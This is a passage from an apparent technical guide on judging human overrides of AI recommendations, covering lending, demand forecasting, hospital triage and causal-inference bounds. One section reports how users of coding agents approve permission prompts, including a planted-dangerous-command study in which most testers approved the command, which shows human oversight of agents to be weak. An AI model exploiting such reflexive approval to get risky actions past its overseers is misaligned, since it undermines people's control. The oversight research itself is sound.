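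Lee also summarises a Wharton business school study in which people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant available. They scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working unaided when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 80% of the time. The unaided group provides D(0), the answers people give without a recommendation, which a log of assisted answers lacks.

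### Counting the same evidence twice

Operators can make mistakes even when they think hard about a recommendation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people with correlation neglect, who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence.

Suppose a loan applicant belongs to a group in which 5% default, which is odds of 1 to 19. A missed payment triples the odds to 3 to 19, a default risk of about 14%. The loan officer has seen the missed payment and estimates the risk at 14%. The model uses the same missed payment and also estimates 14%, which is below its cut-off of 20%, so it recommends approval. The officer should stay at 14%, because the score is based on evidence she has already used. If she treats the score as separate evidence, she triples the odds again to 9 to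 19, or 32%, and refuses the loan.

She and the model had agreed on both the risk and the decision, but the log shows an override. An analyst who assumed that every override began as a disagreement would misread this case of switching away. If the shared evidence of good credit had been stronger, the same error would have left her decision unchanged and made her far too confident in it.

Amin and colleagues split the benefit of advice into the value that the AI's information would add to what the person already knows if she used it ideally, and a penalty for combining the two badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the value. A perfectly rational person never does worse by seeing more information, because she can ignore whatever adds nothing, but someone who counts the same information twice can.

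The outcome then depends on the overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given the person's own:

- With low overlap, even people who combine the information imperfectly gain from the advice.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and they gain only once it becomes accurate enough.
- With high overlap, the best arrangement is the person alone or the AI alone, and never the person with the AI's advice.

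In all three cases, an AI that is accurate enough does best by itself, assuming people never learn to allow for the shared evidence. These results come from a theoretical model, and a company would have to measure the overlap between its own staff's evidence and the AI's to use them. Even so, they explain why an officer's acceptance is weak corroboration when the officer and the AI have used the same credit file, since both judgments may rest on the same missed payment.

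### Approving what a software agent proposes

A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or using other programs. Before it takes a risky step, it may ask the user for permission, which makes the proposed step a recommendation and the user's click a final decision. These systems produce a very large number of paired records, nearly all of which are acceptances.

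Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also describes "approval fatigue", which resembles clinicians' alert fatigue. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%. The company takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

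A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve commands without checking them, since they would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad and they caught every one. Clinicians' override rates have the same limitation.

Anthropic has better evidence from a test with planted errors. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the fall, but testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

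The 13.6% calls for some caution because the testers were working in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the figure to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 13.6% is far from what careful review would produce, and an approval in these conditions is very weak evidence that the command was safe.

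When the agent shows users a plan for the whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to judge against what the user wanted than a single shell command is, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a change. So the same people, using the same product, reject 3% or 39% of proposals depending on what they have to approve.

The prompts that users answer are also a selected group. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. *Running Codex safely* says that users of OpenAI's Codex agent can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. One logged approval may therefore cover many actions that the user never saw.

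Users who approve fewer actions are not necessarily supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. An approval log would not show most of this, or whether a user accepted an output and then rewrote or deleted it, as Lee describes. Lee advises recording the difference between what the AI proposed and what the user kept.

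### Recording a judgement first

The most direct way to find D(0) is to have the operator read the case and enter a decision before the system reveals the recommendation. The operator then sees the recommendation and enters a final decision. The log contains D(0), R and D(1), so every case can be identified as one of the four types. Almog's image experiment worked this way.

Asking officers for a first judgement takes time. If an officer needs 12 minutes to assess an application from scratch and 4 minutes to check a recommendation, asking for a first judgement on all 1,000 applications adds about 133 hours of work. Asking for it on a random 100 adds about 13 hours and still gives an estimate of how common each type is. Lee suggests matching such friction to the stakes, so that people slow down when a decision affects someone's opportunities and aren't interrupted when little depends on it.

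The procedure may also change what it is meant to measure. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and so override the model more often than they do in ordinary work. Others may rush their first answer because they know a recommendation is coming, or try to guess the recommendation and give that, to avoid being seen to disagree with it. Officers who have used the model for years may have learned to answer as it does, so their first answers would differ from those of officers who had never used it.

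Some of these changes may be welcome. Amin and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, in which an interface is designed to make people think before they take advice, as a response to overreliance. But the lender then has to treat the procedure as a new way of working, and the four shares it finds may not describe cases handled the old way. The lender can partly check for this by choosing the cases at random. If officers accept 87% of recommendations in ordinary cases and 80% in cases where they had to answer first, the procedure has changed their final decisions.

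The lender could instead withhold the recommendation in a random set of cases, as a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did with a risk assessment. Officers would decide each case only once, and the lender could use the cases without a recommendation to estimate g, the rate at which officers working alone match the model. But the lender would observe only D(0) or D(1) for each case, so it could again calculate only a range for the number of cases in which an officer switched to follow the recommendation, such as the 90 to 220 above.

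## When does the later outcome show who was right?

Actual demand eventually shows whether a planner was right to change a forecast, but a bank can't observe whether an applicant its officer turned away would have repaid the loan.

### Scoring both forecasts

Suppose the software forecasts demand of 400 units and the planner raises this to 500. If demand turns out to be 460, the software missed by 60 units and the planner by 40, so the adjustment reduced the error. This happens whenever the outcome is on the planner's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is 450 here. The company can check this without knowing what the planner knew, provided demand would have been the same under either forecast.

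One month's result is weak evidence about the planner's judgement, because chance can make a well-reasoned increase to the forecast look wrong or a guess look right. Over thousands of records, luck tends to average out, and the company can see which kinds of adjustment reduce the error.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, did this with more than 60,000 forecasts from 2003 to 2005 at four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues explain in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006) that each record holds the software's forecast for the next period, the final forecast and the actual outcome. The software extrapolated from past sales. Forecasting, marketing, sales and production staff then met to agree on the final figure, so the operator in these records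 is generally a committee.

The three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer adjusted 8% in one product group and 14% in another. The pooled rate is only 19% because the retailer's weekly forecasts make up 84% of the records. Fildes and Goodwin give an average of 75%, which can't be a share of all the records.

At the manufacturers, adjustments lowered the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. (This measure is the average size of the misses, each expressed as a percentage of actual demand.) The overall gain was modest, but large adjustments helped more than small ones, and downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, because demand came in below the software's original forecast. The version of the study that Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) published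 in a forecasting journal reports the same contrast between upward and downward adjustments.

Small adjustments could hardly have affected accuracy, since moving a forecast from 400 to 404 changes the error by at most 4 units. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners often made them to show that they were doing their job. A large change exposes a planner to blame if it fails, so planners probably need a good reason to make one. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of upward adjustments to optimism. They also checked whether promotions had affected sales later than planners expected, and found no evidence of this. But none of the companies kept effective records of why planners had made each adjustment, so optimism remains a plausible guess.

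Because the log lets an analyst score both forecasts, the analyst can also calculate what would have happened under a rule that nobody had tried. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. A bank can't make the same calculation for a ban on refusing applicants whom the model would approve.

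The 20-point figure warrants some caution. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of demand, but a forecast of 300 for a product that sells 100 misses by 200%, so a few excessive increases can dominate the average. The manufacturers' upward adjustments averaged 57.5%, with a median of only 20.2%, so some were very large. The calculation also assumes that planners who could no longer raise forecasts would have kept lowering others exactly as before.

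The retailer's planners looked far worse. Their upward adjustments raised the error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of those adjustments were too large or in the wrong direction. But the planners were often choosing a stock level high enough that the shops would rarely run out, rather than estimating likely demand. A planner might turn a forecast of 500 into 550 while still expecting to sell 500. Comparing the 550 with sales counts the safety margin as an error. The planners may still have chosen badly, since the retailer had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, but we can't tell from these scores.

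This evidence is about twenty years old, and the software was simple even for its time. The percentages may not apply to systems that already account for promotions, because planners have less to add to those forecasts. The same scoring method can be used on any log that records the software's forecast, the planner's revised forecast and the outcome.

### What the bank can work out about its overrides

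The invented lender's officers approved 60 applicants the model recommended refusing and refused 70 it recommended approving. Because of selective labels, the lender knows whether the 60 repaid but not whether the 70 would have. Let u be the number of those 70 who would have defaulted. As before, a decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default.

| Disputed applicants | Officers correct | Model correct |
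|---|---|---|
| 60 approved against the model | 48 | 12 |
| 70 refused against the model | u | 70 − u |

The number of correct decisions the officers made minus the number the model made is (48 + u) − (12 + 70 − u), or 2u − 34. Since u can be anything from 0 to 70, the officers made between 34 fewer and 106 more correct decisions than the model per 1,000 applications. Both made equally many correct decisions if u = 17, a default rate of 24.3% among the 70.

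The range from −34 to +106 gives the possible values but not their probabilities, so the fact that most of it is positive doesn't mean the officers probably did better than the model. At the midpoint, where u = 35, half of these applicants would have defaulted even though the model recommended approving all of them.

The 240 applicants whom both the model and the officers refused drop out of this comparison, as noted earlier. If w of them would have defaulted, the totals of correct decisions are:

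- officers: 567 + 48 + u + w = 615 + u + w
- model: 567 + (70 − u) + 12 + w = 649 − u + w

Subtracting one total from the other removes w. An analyst who calculated a separate range for each total would get 615 to 925 for the officers and 579 to 889 for the model. Comparing the worst case for each with the best case for the other would then put the officers' lead between −274 and +346, but neither extreme can occur. A lead of −274 would require the same 240 applicants to all be good borrowers when the analyst scores the officers and all be defaulters when the analyst scores the model.

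The break-even point also has a sampling error. It is always five more than the number of defaults among the 60 approvals. Another 60 similar loans could easily have produced 6 or 18 defaults instead of 12, which would have made the break-even point 11 or 23.

### Choosing what to count

Counting correct decisions treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few banks would accept. Suppose refusing a good borrower costs 1 unit and a default costs 5. The officers' 60 approvals then cost 12 × 5 = 60 units in defaults, while the model would have lost 48 units by refusing the 48 who repaid. Among the other 70 applicants, u of whom would have defaulted, the officers' refusals cost 70 − u and the model's approvals would have cost 5u. In total, the officers' decisions cost 6u − 82 units less than the model's would have, so they break even at u = 13.7, a default rate of 19.5% among the 70.

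If a default costs c times as much as a good loan refused, the break-even point is

u = 12 + 10 / (c + 1).

This threshold lies between 12 and 22 for any value of c. If more than 22 of the 70 would have defaulted, the officers lent to fewer defaulters and turned away fewer repayers than the model would have, so they did better at any cost ratio. If fewer than 12 would have defaulted, the model did better on both counts. Between 12 and 22, the officers lent to fewer defaulters but turned away more repayers, so who did better depends on how much weight the bank gives each mistake.

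Other common measures have their own turning points in the same interval:

| Measure | Officers do better if u is above |
|---|---|
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 12 |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 13.1 |
| Total cost, if a default costs five times a good loan refused | 13.7 |
| Number of correct decisions | 17 |
| Share of would-be repayers approved | 22 |

If 15 of the 70 would have defaulted, the officers do better than the model on the first three measures and worse on the last two. A bank should therefore choose its measure before it estimates u. Otherwise, the result it prefers may influence which measure it chooses.

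Sometimes the log alone is enough to tell whether the officers or the model made more correct decisions. Suppose the officers had made the same 60 approvals against the model but only 30 refusals. Their lead in correct decisions would be between 6 and 66, so they would be ahead whatever those 30 applicants would have done. This happens when the officers' known lead on the approvals, here 48 − 12 = 36, is larger than the number of disputed refusals.

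### The general result behind the cancellation

Guerdan and colleagues prove that the same cancellation works for any values a bank attaches to its decisions. Let V(d, y) be the value of decision d for an applicant whose outcome under approval is y. The total value of the officers' decisions minus the total value of the model's, per applicant, is the sum over y = 0 and y = 1 of

[V(1, y) − V(0, y)] × [P(R = 0, D = 1, Y(1) = y) − P(R = 1, D = 0, Y(1) = y)].

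The second bracket includes only disagreements, because both policies earn the same value when R and D match. The first bracket is how much better it is to approve an applicant of a given type than to refuse. For the bank with the five-to-one costs, this is +1 for a repayer and −5 for a defaulter, which gives 6u − 82 again.

The paper also shows that, for the number of correct decisions, the separate method gives a wider range than the direct method, by at least twice the uncertainty about the applicants whom both policies refuse. In the loan table that uncertainty is 240 applicants. The separate range is 620 wide and the direct one is 140 wide, so the difference is 480, exactly twice the uncertainty. The direct method therefore narrows the range most where both the model and the staff refuse most people, as they might in selective hiring.

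For some measures, w cancels only partly because the denominators differ. The share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, for example, is (u + w)/310 for the officers and (12 + w)/300 for the model. Even so, bounding the difference directly puts the officers between 6.6 percentage points behind and 18.6 ahead. Bounding each share separately would put them between 84 points behind and 96 ahead.

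Guerdan and colleagues use the medical counterpart of this measure to compare two ways of choosing patients for a programme of extra care. In one, doctors decided after seeing an algorithm's risk score, and in the other the algorithm would decide alone. A lender makes the same comparison when it asks whether its officers' overrides were worthwhile. The data were a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records, built to have the same means and correlations as the originals, and the analysis assumed a limit on how much private information had influenced the doctors.

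Under the direct method, the algorithm alone performed worse than the doctors in every patient group except White patients under 65, for whom the range included zero. With separate ranges, the result was clear only for patients aged 65 and over. Both analyses used the same data and assumption, so the direct method's extra conclusions came entirely from not counting the cases where the algorithm and doctors agreed twice. Guerdan and colleagues warn that the results are an illustration, not a final assessment of the programme, because the analysis was narrow and the data were synthetic.

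In simulations with few records, the wider range contained the true difference more often than the narrower one, because its extra width left room for estimation errors. A lender with a short log should therefore put a confidence interval around each end of the direct range before drawing a conclusion from it.

Guerdan and colleagues note that the ranges tend to be uninformative if the proposed policy also uses private information. A bank can use the ranges to compare its officers with a new model, but it will learn little about whether more experienced officers would have done better.

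### How risky could the refused applicants be?

A range from −34 to +106 gives a bank little to act on, and its upper end is far-fetched, since it requires all 70 refused applicants to be defaulters. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow such ranges by limiting how far the risk of refused applicants may differ from the risk of funded applicants with the same recorded features. For applicants with features x, they define the gap

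δ(x) = P(default | refused, x) − P(default | funded, x).

The bank can estimate the default rate of funded applicants with features x, and the share of all applicants with those features that it refused. If it had funded them all, their default rate would have been the funded applicants' rate plus the share refused times δ(x), where δ(x) is the default rate refused applicants would have had minus the funded applicants' rate. For example, if funded applicants of some type default at 20%, the bank refused a quarter of that type, and δ is at most 10 percentage points, then the rate for the whole type would be at most 22.5%.

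Setting δ to zero means assuming that the officers' private information had no bearing on risk, and gives a single answer. Allowing δ to take any possible value gives the widest bounds. An analyst can choose limits anywhere between these extremes, either in percentage points or as a ratio of the two default rates.

For the 70 disputed refusals, the obvious comparison is with the 630 applicants whom the model and the officers both approved, of whom 10% defaulted:

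| Assumed default risk of the 70 | u | Officers' lead in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0 to 70 | −34 to +106 |
| Same as the agreed approvals | 7 | −20 |
| Between the same and twice as high | 7 to 14 | −20 to −6 |
| Between the same and three times as high | 7 to 21 | −20 to +8 |

The officers did better only if the applicants they refused would have defaulted at a rate of at least 24.3%, which is 2.43 times the 10% rate among agreed approvals. If a default costs five times as much as refusing a good loan, the threshold falls to 1.95 times the rate among agreed approvals.

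The bank can now ask a more specific question than whether its officers are good, namely whether they could identify, among applicants the model rated safe, a group who would default more than twice as often as the rest. For a rough comparison, funded applicants the model recommended rejecting defaulted at 20%, twice the rate of those it recommended approving. But the officers funded only 60 of the 300 applicants it recommended rejecting, and probably chose the better ones, so the model may separate good and bad borrowers more sharply than that ratio suggests.

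The lower limit in the table also rests on an assumption that the 70 were no safer than the agreed approvals. But officers who refuse applicants because the type of loan is unfamiliar or a guarantor is missing might well turn away some very safe borrowers.

### Using the recorded features

Comparing the 70 with all 630 agreed approvals makes the officers' task look harder than it was, because officers tend to refuse applicants who also look weaker on paper. Suppose the bank splits the applicants by score:

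| Model's score | Both approved | Of these, default | Refused against the model | Defaults expected at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 420 | 21 (5%) | 20 | 1 |
| Weaker | 210 | 42 (20%) | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 630 | 63 (10%) | 70 | 11 |

If refused applicants were as risky as approved ones with similar scores, 11 of the 70 would have defaulted, not 7. The officers still need 17 defaults to break even, but that is only 1.55 times the expected number. Much of the gap that their private information seemed to have to explain came from differences in scores, which the model already had. This is why Rambachan and colleagues set their limits separately for each set of features, and it is a good reason for a lender to log the score as well as the recommendation.

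Rambachan and colleagues tried the method on 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applicants received a loan, and 2.0% of the loans defaulted within five months. An application counted as funded only if the bank approved it and the customer accepted the terms, so some outcomes are missing because customers turned down the loan, perhaps for a better offer elsewhere, and not because an officer rejected the application.

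In one test, Rambachan and colleagues examined a credit score trained on funded loans. Among funded applications, its average squared error was 24.2% larger for people below the median income than for those above it. This disparity could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, a threshold they call the breakdown level. A bank that wants to dismiss the disparity has to argue that the true ratio is at least that high.

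Other conclusions depended more on what was assumed about unfunded applicants. The score's AUC was 0.637 on the assumption that they matched funded ones. If they could be up to 1.5 times as risky, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575, not much better than random order, to 0.705. The assumption also affects who gets credit. The researchers built a second score that allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as risky. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

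### Where the limits can come from

A limit on δ has to come from outside the log. One source is a proxy, a related outcome that is observed for everyone. Refused applicants often have other debts, and a credit bureau may have records of whether they repaid them.

Suppose 20 of the 70 refused applicants later default on a credit card. Among the bank's own borrowers, card and loan outcomes match in 90% of cases. If the same is true of the 70, the card outcome differs from what the loan outcome would have been for 7 of them. At one extreme, all 7 defaulted on the card but would have repaid the loan, so u is 13. At the other, all 7 paid their card but would have defaulted on the loan, so u is 27. The officers' lead then lies between −8 and +20. This range includes zero, so it still doesn't show who was right, but its width is 28 instead of 140.

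The 90% figure is the weak point, because Rambachan and colleagues' version of this method assumes that the proxy is as reliable for refused applicants as for funded ones. That assumption could fail if being refused a loan pushes people to rely on their cards, and so makes them more likely to default on them.

Some methods assume limits on the officers' behaviour instead of the applicants' risk. The marginal sensitivity model, which Guerdan and colleagues used for the medical programme, caps how far private information may have shifted the odds of a positive decision. For a yes-or-no outcome, this cap also limits the ratio between the default rates of refused and funded applicants. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to state the limit on outcomes directly, because it is hard to say how much an unrecorded fact influenced a past decision. That seems right for a bank, whose managers are used to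 discussing default rates. Where cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers, as in some bail courts, differences in how strict those decision-makers are can also provide limits.

### When no missing outcome could save the model

The lender might also ask whether some other rule using the same recorded features would beat its current model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that the lender can sometimes answer this from a log without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

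The paper judges a rule by its error rate in each of two groups, such as two racial groups, and by the gap between the groups' approval rates. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. To test the current rule, the analyst fills in every missing outcome so that the rule is correct. The analyst assumes that refused applicants would have repaid if the rule would approve them and defaulted if it would refuse them.

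Suppose the model recommends approving all 100 applicants in a category. Officers approved 80 of them, and 55 of those 80 defaulted. The assumption most favorable to the model is that all 20 refused applicants would have repaid, which gives 45 repayers and 55 defaulters. Approving everyone would then produce 55 errors, and refusing everyone would produce 45. If any of the 20 would have defaulted, the gap would be larger, so refusing everyone makes at least 10 fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are.

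The generous assumption is enough because departing from it never helps the current rule against a rival. Changing the assumed value of one missing outcome gives the current rule an extra error. A rival that would have made the same decision also gains an error, so the difference between them stays the same, while a rival that disagreed has one fewer error and moves further ahead. If the current rule fails this test, the paper's method constructs a single alternative that lowers the error rate in both groups without widening the gap in approval rates. Its improvement is the largest that can be guaranteed for both groups without knowing the missing outcomes.

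Passing the test shows only that the current rule is on the frontier for at least one way of filling in the missing outcomes, which may be an unlikely one. The test also compares only rules based on recorded features, so it can show that a lender should change its model, but not whether officers with private information were right to override it. Finally, the test requires every recorded type of applicant to include some funded people who repaid and some who defaulted. A bank that has never lent to applicants below a certain score doesn't meet this condition, and it can confirm this from its own data.

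To get a single estimate of the frontier, the paper makes the assumption described earlier, which amounts to setting δ to zero. The analyst can then weight the observed outcomes to stand in for the missing ones. If officers funded one in four applicants of some type, each funded applicant of that type counts four times. According to the paper, this can fail if decisions drew on "soft information" such as interviews, documents or free text.

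That objection is serious for a lender judging its officers, because soft information is often the best reason to override a model. For the 70 refusals, the assumption gives a u of 7 and puts the model ahead by 20 correct decisions. If the bank uses the scores, u is 11 and the model is ahead by 12. Both results depend on treating the officers as if they had picked the 70 at random from applicants with the same features.

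## Why can outcomes after overrides not be compared directly with outcomes after acceptances?

Unlike a bank, a hospital can observe an outcome in every case, whether the doctor admits the patient or sends them home. It still can't judge overrides simply by comparing outcomes, because admission affects the outcome and doctors don't choose whom to admit at random. A difference in outcomes therefore mixes the effect of the decision with differences between the patients.

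### A hospital example

Suppose a model recommends discharging 1,000 emergency patients. Of these, 100 are severely ill in a way that the doctor can see and the model can't, and 900 are mildly ill. The doctor overrides the model in 100 cases, admitting 80 severe and 20 mild patients. The hospital then counts how many patients come to harm within a month:

| Patients | Admitted (override) | Harmed | Discharged (acceptance) | Harmed |
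|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 0 (0%) | 880 | 22 (2.5%) |
| Total | 100 | 16 (16%) | 900 | 32 (3.6%) |

The doctor's overrides averted about 24.5 harms, even though 16% of patients came to harm after overrides and only 3.6% after acceptances. If she had followed the model, about 40 of the 80 severe patients she admitted would have come to harm instead of 16, and discharging the 20 mild patients would have added an expected 0.5 harms in total. A manager who had only the totals might wrongly conclude that she should override less.

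Severity confounds the comparison because it affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's risk. Admission is associated with less harm among severe patients and among mild ones, but with more harm when the two groups are combined. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, give the example that people who drink more champagne may live longer overall but die earlier than people with the same income who drink less.

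The two parts of the raw comparison can be written out. Let D = 1 stand for admission, D = 0 for discharge and Y = 1 for harm (in the loan example, Y = 1 was the good outcome). Then

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

The first term on the right is the effect of admission on the patients the doctor admitted, here −24.5 percentage points. The bracketed term is the difference in risk there would have been between the two groups if she had discharged everyone, which is 40.5% − 3.6%, or 36.9 points. The manager sees only their sum, 12.4 points, and can't separate the two parts using the log alone.

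A raw comparison can even rank doctors backwards. Suppose two colleagues see identical groups of 1,000 patients and also admit 100 each. One picks patients at random, and the other admits only mild cases:

| Patients admitted | Harm after override | Harm after acceptance | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 severe, 20 mild | 16% | 3.6% | 24.5 |
| 10 severe, 90 mild (at random) | 2% | 7.25% | 5.25 |
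| 100 mild | 0% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

The doctor who admits only mild patients does the least good, even though that doctor's overrides look the best. The gap between the two harm rates equals the true effect only for the doctor who picks patients at random, where both are 5.25 points.

This is a problem for any organisation that plans to use outcomes to tell good overrides from bad ones. Singh and colleagues propose learning from clinicians' overrides which actions are best, and discarding what the system has learned if its preferred actions correlate with worse outcomes. In the hospital above, that check could discard a system that had correctly learned to admit severe patients. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a patient who ends up in hospital after an override might have ended up there anyway. They say that methods for separating cause from correlation are required, but they don't develop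 any.

### Matching and weighting

Now suppose that a triage nurse had recorded the severity of every patient's illness. The analyst could then compare like with like.

Matching pairs each overridden case with an accepted case that has the same recorded features. The 80 severe patients whom the doctor admitted must be matched with severe patients she discharged. There are only 20 of these, so each is matched with four admitted patients. At the matched patients' harm rates, discharging the admitted patients would have led to 80 × 50% + 20 × 2.5% = 40.5 harms. Only 16 occurred, so matching correctly estimates that the overrides prevented 24.5 harms. The estimate is imprecise because each additional harm among the 20 severe discharged patients would raise it by 4.

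Inverse probability weighting keeps all the accepted cases and counts each one more heavily the rarer acceptance was for cases of its kind. The average outcome if the operator had always followed the recommendation is approximately

(1/n) × Σ 1{Dᵢ = Rᵢ} × Yᵢ / P(D = Rᵢ | Xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all n cases. The term 1{Dᵢ = Rᵢ} equals 1 if the operator accepted the recommendation in case i and 0 otherwise. The probability in the denominator, often called the propensity score, is the chance of acceptance for a case with features Xᵢ.

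The doctor discharged 20% of the severe patients, so each discharged severe patient has a weight of 1/0.20 = 5. She discharged 97.8% of the mild patients, so each discharged mild patient has a weight of about 1.02. The 10 harms among discharged severe patients count as 50, and the 22 among discharged mild patients count as 22.5. Discharging everyone would have led to 72.5 harms. There were 48 harms under the doctor's decisions, which again gives a difference of 24.5.

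This figure applies to the patients she chose. Admitting the other 900 would have averted only 28 more harms, or about 3 per 100 beds.

The features in X must also have been settled before the decision. For instance, adjusting for a complication that arose later on the ward could remove part of the effect the hospital wants to measure.

### The two conditions

Both methods depend on the same two assumptions that could give a lender exact values instead of ranges. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes. It holds if the log contains everything that drove the decision. Positivity means that cases with each set of features x that occurs must sometimes receive each decision, or 0 < P(D = 1 | X = x) < 1.

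Unconfoundedness requires the analyst to record only facts that affect both the decision and the outcome. A bed shortage can go unrecorded if it changes whom the doctor admits but not how ill patients are or how well they would do. Merkov and colleagues note that, in online recommendations, an analyst can also ignore a feature that affects clicks if it played no part in choosing what to show.

If the nurse had not recorded severity, all 1,000 patients would look alike, and the analyst would estimate a 90% probability of discharge for each. Weighting would then reproduce the raw rates. The analyst would predict 35.6 harms if the doctor had discharged everyone and conclude that her overrides had caused 12.4 harms, when they had actually averted 24.5. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the log.

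Recording severity may not be enough either, because the comparison also depends on why the doctor sent 20 severe patients home. If the ward was full that night, those 20 may be a fair comparison for the 80 she admitted. If she judged them to be the least ill of the severe patients, their 50% risk understates the risk for the 80. At a true risk of 60% for the 80, her overrides averted 32.5 harms. The analyst could then set limits on how far the two groups might differ, as a bank can for refused applicants, and report a range instead of a single number.

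A very consistent doctor causes the opposite difficulty. If she had admitted all 100 severe patients and no one else, 20 would have come to harm, and the log would contain no discharged severe patients to compare them with. Without further assumptions, the net effect of her overrides could be anything from causing 20 harms to preventing 80.

Estimates also become unstable when positivity is nearly violated. The doctor admitted only 20 of 900 mild patients, so to estimate the harms if she admitted everyone, an analyst must weight each of those 20 by 45. A single harm among them would raise the estimated total number of harms from 20 to 65. Analysts sometimes cap such weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it.

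Better records make unconfoundedness more plausible but can make positivity harder to satisfy. When the log includes more of the reasons for each decision, analysts can predict the decisions better, but fewer comparable cases received the opposite decision. Adjustment works best if something unrelated to the patients' risk, such as that full ward, also influenced the decisions.

Even with a complete record of what the doctor knew, the comparison can be misleading because organisations may observe outcomes better after one decision than after the other. Singh and colleagues point out that patients seek care elsewhere or change insurers. If the hospital missed a quarter of the harms among discharged patients, the weighted estimate would fall from 24.5 to 14.4.

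The other concerns repeated decisions. A doctor may adjust a drug each month in response to a blood test result that last month's dose affected. Adjusting for the test results in the ordinary way would hide some of the drug's effect, but leaving them out would bring back the confounding. Singh and colleagues refer readers to g-methods, a family of techniques for this situation.

### When the probabilities are on record

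Online platforms often choose what to show people partly at random, and their software can log the probability of each choice. Suppose an algorithm had admitted severe patients with probability 80% and mild ones with probability 2.2%, and had logged each patient's probability. An analyst could calculate the weights of 5 and 1.02 from those probabilities and arrive at 72.5 harms, even if the log did not record severity.

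A doctor doesn't decide at random, and her log entry doesn't give the chance that she would have decided otherwise. The analyst has to estimate that chance from how often she admitted patients who look similar in the log. The estimate can use only recorded features, so any private information that affected both her decision and the patient's risk will bias the comparison of outcomes.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how useful a small amount of recorded randomness can be. In one example, a language model writes messages asking people to approve a loan. It may write guilt appeals mainly for readers who are susceptible to guilt, which would confound a comparison between readers who received guilt appeals and readers who did not. But if the model writes two messages for each reader, one with a guilt appeal and one without,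 and the platform sends one at random, the reader's character can affect what the two messages say but not which one the reader sees.

The analyst therefore needs only the features of both messages, the relative probability of sending each, and the reader's response. The analyst does not need a record of why the language model wrote that pair. The result is the combined effect of guilt appeals, as the language model writes them, and whatever else tends to accompany them in its messages.

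An override entry records the option taken and an option passed over, but the operator chose between them for reasons, some of which may also predict the outcome. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't make those choices random.

Automated systems can lose their advantage when the analysis omits a feature the system used. Merkov and colleagues, at the advertising company Criteo, simulate a team that adds a second user feature to its recommendation system for a day, then drops it to save engineering effort. The team trains the next model on that day's log without the second feature. The new model's estimates of which recommendations work are less accurate, and the click rate falls. It recovers a day later, when the training log again comes from a system that did not use the feature.

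In a second simulation, two versions of the system run side by side and learn from the same log. The version without the extra feature performs worse throughout the test. Training each version on its own log fixes the problem but leaves each with less data. A hospital that discards doctors' free-text notes before analysing overrides makes a similar mistake, and it can't recover the information by waiting a day.

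### Bail decisions in Utah

Few organisations can claim to have recorded everything an operator knew. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where that claim is unusually plausible. In four Utah counties, judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's affidavit (a sworn statement of a paragraph or two), and the results of any online criminal-history search they chose to run.

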